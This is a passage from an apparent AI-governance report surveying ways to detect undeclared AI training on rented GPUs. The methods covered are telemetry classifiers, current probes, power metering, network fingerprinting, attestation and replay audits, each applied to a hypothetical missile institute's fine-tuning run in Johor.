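Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could recognise training from nine standard readings taken once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then tested a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on runs it had not been trained on. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work.

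All nine readings are on Nvidia's list for Fleet Intelligence, so Nvidia or a provider could try a similar classifier on data the agent already collects, as long as the agent took readings often enough. Rahman and Tajdari's data included eight-GPU servers and models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the Johor run is within the range they tested. At 3.6 hours, the run would give the classifier 432 separate half-minute windows to classify, so undisguised training of that length would be hard to miss.

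Recognising training would narrow an inspector's search, but not by much. Suppose a data centre has 1,250 eight-chip servers and 100 of them are training, including the missile institute's. At the published error rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 35 of the other 1,150. If the inspector picked a flagged server at random, the chance that it was the institute's would be about 1 in 134, up from 1 in 1,250. A location check would not change the odds. Running the classifier again might remove the 35 mistakes, but not the 98 servers that lawful customers really were using for training.

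The classifier treats all training alike. It would assign the same label to the hospital's tumour model and the institute's radar model, and its categories do not separate fine-tuning from training from scratch.

How much an inspector can trust the readings depends on who might falsify them. A customer who rents a virtual machine does not control the underlying operating system, so an honest provider can read the sensors with existing tools. If the inspector suspects the provider or a host government, the readings need stronger protection. Rahman and Tajdari call for sensors that the operator cannot falsify, signed transmission of the readings and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, state that tamper-resistant ways of reading the sensors and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. *Timing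 and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a method for inspectors who trust neither the server nor the chip, which uses delays in computation and memory access to infer whether a GPU is in use but reveals little about why.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training as other work. The classifier still detected most attempts, but its detection rate fell to 43% in the hardest case. But a developer would have little need to disguise training on the Johor server, because fine-tuning is normal there.

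Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reinforcement learning already makes the distinction less clear because it involves generating many answers, as inference does.

### Measuring a chip's current from outside

An inspector who does not trust the chip's own sensors can attach a separate one. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other workloads. They recorded each model answering queries and undergoing three forms of training, including full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, and is the method the developer in Johor would probably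 use.

One classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's current at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters, which it doesn't do during inference. The current drops because the update mostly involves moving data in and out of memory.

The method works from a very short recording, and the operator cannot falsify the reading in software. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training. Their classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time until they added a test for the update itself. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

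*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of probe and chip, but its monitor learned what permitted work looks like rather than what training looks like. The monitor learned from recordings of a model answering queries and of an idle chip, then raised an alarm at any other activity. In a day of testing, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the queries, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

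One alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, but if the rate it implies held at a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need a much lower rate or some way to screen out the false alarms.

An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, not necessarily training. Its alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged training runs in which the program discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The recordings of permitted work must also be complete and honest. Kimpson found that leaving out one kind of permitted work could cause constant alarms, while including some training could make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

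This approach suits a data centre that has agreed to run only a short list of workloads. It works poorly for the Johor server because the provider rents it to a new customer every week and cannot record each customer's work in advance. If the provider put fine-tuning on the list, the hospital and the missile institute could both pass.

Neither experiment is close to a working inspection system. Each used a single GPU, and the model in Kimpson's experiment had only 168 million parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a real system to need physical access to the chips and probably continuous monitoring on site. It might also need a probe for every chip, since neither experiment tested one probe on several chips at once.

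### Estimating the amount of work from power

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format and the values in the calculation. An operator could therefore use the same electricity for many low-energy operations or a few high-energy ones.

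In the worst case, the power record alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full-speed capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. Several extra checks, including recomputing the declared work, lowered the limit to 5.9%.

If the A100 result of 5.9% carried over to the H100, an operator could still hide almost one small conversion run a day. At full speed, the eight H100s in Johor could perform about 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a day, and 5.9% of that is about 4.1 × 10^19. The institute's conversion run needs 4.2 × 10^19.

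### Metering a whole data centre

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be much less intrusive than thousands of probes. In a large training run, many chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations of undisguised training, the program detected at least 96% of large runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They have not yet tested it on a real data centre.

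In the simulations, one dominant job takes 90% of the computing power. Four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the other 5%. These smaller jobs are present whether the dominant job is training or inference, so the program has to ignore them to tell which type the dominant job is. A fine-tuning run on eight chips out of 10,000 would use about 0.08% of the site's computing power.

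*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, finds that outsiders cannot distinguish a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, from other large electricity users by the size of its load. This is consistent with the simulations, in which the inspector already knows that the site is an AI data centre and has a fast meter on its power supply, but neither approach would find the Johor run.

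### Measuring network traffic

When a training run uses several servers, the servers constantly exchange the results of each step. An inspector could look for this traffic by attaching taps, devices that copy data from a cable, to the connections between servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers taps on the connections between individual chips. At 100 gigabytes per second, one of these taps would copy about 1,300 terabytes during the 3.6-hour run, so an inspector would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it arrived.

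Taps between servers would miss the main traffic of the Johor run, because all eight chips are in one server. *How to Catch a GPU* makes a similar point about whole data centres, where the traffic typical of training stays on the internal network and outsiders cannot observe it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the same traffic to prevent large training runs. A site could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links would have enough capacity for a model's answers but not for the exchanges that a larger training run needs. The limit would not affect a job that fits on eight chips.

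The run does leave some trace on the data centre's outside connection. The server makes a large download when it fetches the model and uploads the new weights a few hours later. An observer might guess from this pattern that somebody had adapted a model, but ordinary backups and file transfers could look similar.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use the traffic into and out of an AI cluster as evidence without giving inspectors a copy. A device on each outside connection would calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passed through. The operator would keep the original data. Inspectors could later ask for a particular piece, and a secure facility would check it against its fingerprint and examine it without showing it to them.

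Requesting random pieces can be efficient. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 requests would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had misreported one record in a thousand. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively little for parts.

The proposed design is for data centres that answer queries from the public, where the operator can decrypt the traffic. A customer renting the Johor server could encrypt its own connection. The provider would then have to demand the customer's keys, or the inspectors would have fingerprints of data that only the customer could read. The proposal also leaves open how to decide whether a workload is allowed.

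### Attesting the software

Attestation can cover the software on a server as well as a chip's identity. When the software starts, protected hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it. A checker then compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of an approved program.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence uses attestation to confirm that a GPU's firmware and configuration match the official versions. This can reveal tampering with the chip, but it does not cover the program a customer runs on it.

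Attesting the customer's program would be more informative. It could show that the server had loaded a particular training program, and a provider could refuse to start any program not on an approved list. But the hospital and the missile institute could use the same free software to fine-tune their models. The two programs' fingerprints would be identical unless they also covered the training data, and even then the checker would learn only that the data differed.

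Loading a program also does not prove that that program trained the finished model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a more complete check. The developer declares the training method in advance, and the system produces a signed record that links each training update to the one before it. The checker confirms that the record is unbroken and leads to the finished model, then recalculates some of the updates.

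Protected hardware can make an inspector's work harder, because the feature that makes the proof trustworthy can also hide the customer's data from the provider. A hospital may need that protection for patient scans, but a missile institute would benefit from it equally.

### Recomputing part of a run

Repeating a whole training run would be expensive, and the result might not match even if the developer had been honest. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that training from different random starting values produces different but equally valid models. A short stretch of training is easier to check. If the developer has saved the model's exact state and the data that came next, another computer can repeat a few steps and compare the result. The results may still differ slightly between types of chip, according to *OVIG* (2026).

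Xia, Xu and Wang built such a system for fine-tuning (*ReplayAudit*, 2026). The company doing the training records every step and saves the full state at regular intervals. It seals the records cryptographically so that it cannot change them later. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the records are sealed. For each step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it and repeats the training from there.

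The chance of catching a false record depends on how many there are. If one step in a 200-step run is false, an auditor who picks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of picking it. If ten steps are false, the chance of picking at least one rises to 41%. Xia and colleagues also tried using the recorded readings to choose suspicious steps. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests but raised it by 38% in a third, where the false steps did not stand out.

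The method would take little computing time for the Johor run. If the run were divided into 200 steps, each would cover 500,000 tokens and take about 65 seconds. Repeating ten of them on an identical server would take about 11 minutes, plus the time to work forward from the saved states. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter model would be larger than any they report testing.

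The main obstacle is that the customer has to cooperate. *ReplayAudit* is for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether that company did the work properly. In Johor, the provider would be checking its customer, and the customer would have to keep the records. A provider could make record-keeping a condition of every rental, but a customer who trained a model without declaring it would leave nothing to recompute. The provider would need sensor readings to notice the omission.

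If the customer did cooperate, the audit would show that it had trained the declared model on the declared data. Xia and colleagues do not try to address harmful data that the developer declares. The missile institute could submit accurate records of training on military text, and every sample would match.

### Judging the purpose

An audit that recomputes samples does, however, show the data to someone who could judge it. Ten of the 200 steps would contain about five million tokens, as much text as 37 long books. If the institute had used mostly military documents, an auditor who read a few pages would probably notice. The auditor would also hold saved states of the model and could test them on military questions, as the developers of the Korean defence model tested theirs.

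This would greatly reduce confidentiality. In the example of the 1,250 servers, 99 of the 100 customers who were training had lawful reasons. To find the institute by reading data, auditors might have to open the hospital's scans, another company's designs and many other files that their owners have good reason to protect. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to build a data centre that governments on both sides trust to recompute sensitive work. Persuading a hundred private customers to trust one may be no easier.

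Cryptography can reduce the exposure of a developer's data, but only by withholding evidence of what the training is for. Xia and colleagues cite systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it followed a declared training procedure without revealing the data. An auditor with such a proof could be confident that the fine-tuning was genuine but still not know whether the data showed tumours or radars.

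A secure facility like the one in Cankaya and colleagues' proposal might offer a compromise. A program inside it could search the data for signs of military use and report only the suspicious cases. Somebody would first have to decide what counts as suspicious, and the program would still miss some military uses and flag some harmless ones. Satellite photographs labelled for air-defence radars would be easy to classify, but engineering manuals might not be.

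Even complete access to the data would not always show whether a run was lawful. If the missile institute in Johor used the same public documents, program and open-weight model as the Korean defence project, the two computations could be identical. Only the customer's identity and its plans for the model would make one run lawful and the other a violation.
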